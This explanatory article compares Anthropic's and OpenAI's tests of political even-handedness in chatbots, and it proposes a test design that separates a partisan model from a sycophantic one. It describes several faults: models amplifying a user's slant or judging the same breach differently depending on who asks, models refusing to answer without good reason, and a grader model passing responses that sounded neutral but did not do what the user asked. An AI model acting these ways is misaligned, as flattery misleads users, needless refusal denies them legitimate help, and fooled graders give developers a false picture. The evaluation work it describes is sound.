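Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The companies have all since released newer models. The comparison was not entirely fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives its model), while the others ran with theirs. Claude's system prompt included specific instructions to be politically balanced, which Anthropic notes can make a substantial difference.

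Using Claude to grade Claude is a concern. As an alternative grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

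OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five political slants. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly liberal version condemns "racist border militarization", and the strongly conservative one describes an invasion. A model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not depend on the slant.

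GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older model o3 had the worst average bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones. This could reflect a political lean, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative, since the questions differ in content as well as slant.

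Anthropic's test is a form of joint evaluation, and OpenAI's is closer to separate evaluation. A grader that sees both responses can notice that one side got three careful paragraphs and the other a short list, but it may also penalise a model for reporting that the evidence favours one side. Grading responses separately avoids that comparison, and the developer can still compare average scores across slants.

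Ordinary users may also disagree with the companies' graders. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Users' perceptions matter for trust, but they can also reflect partisanship, so they are not a neutral standard for the graders.

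Both companies' tests vary the position or slant of the request. A developer looking for the double standard in the leaflet case should keep the conduct fixed and vary both the volunteers' party and the user's. The table shows two models that would fail in different ways.

| Whose volunteers broke the rule | Who asks | Model biased towards A | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A supporter | Trivial | Trivial |
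| A's | B supporter | Trivial | Serious |
| B's | A supporter | Serious | Serious |
| B's | B supporter | Serious | Trivial |

A test that changed only the volunteers' party and averaged over users would catch the biased model but miss the sycophantic one, because it calls each party's breach trivial half the time. To catch the sycophantic model, the developer has to compare the answers that supporters of different parties get about the same volunteers.
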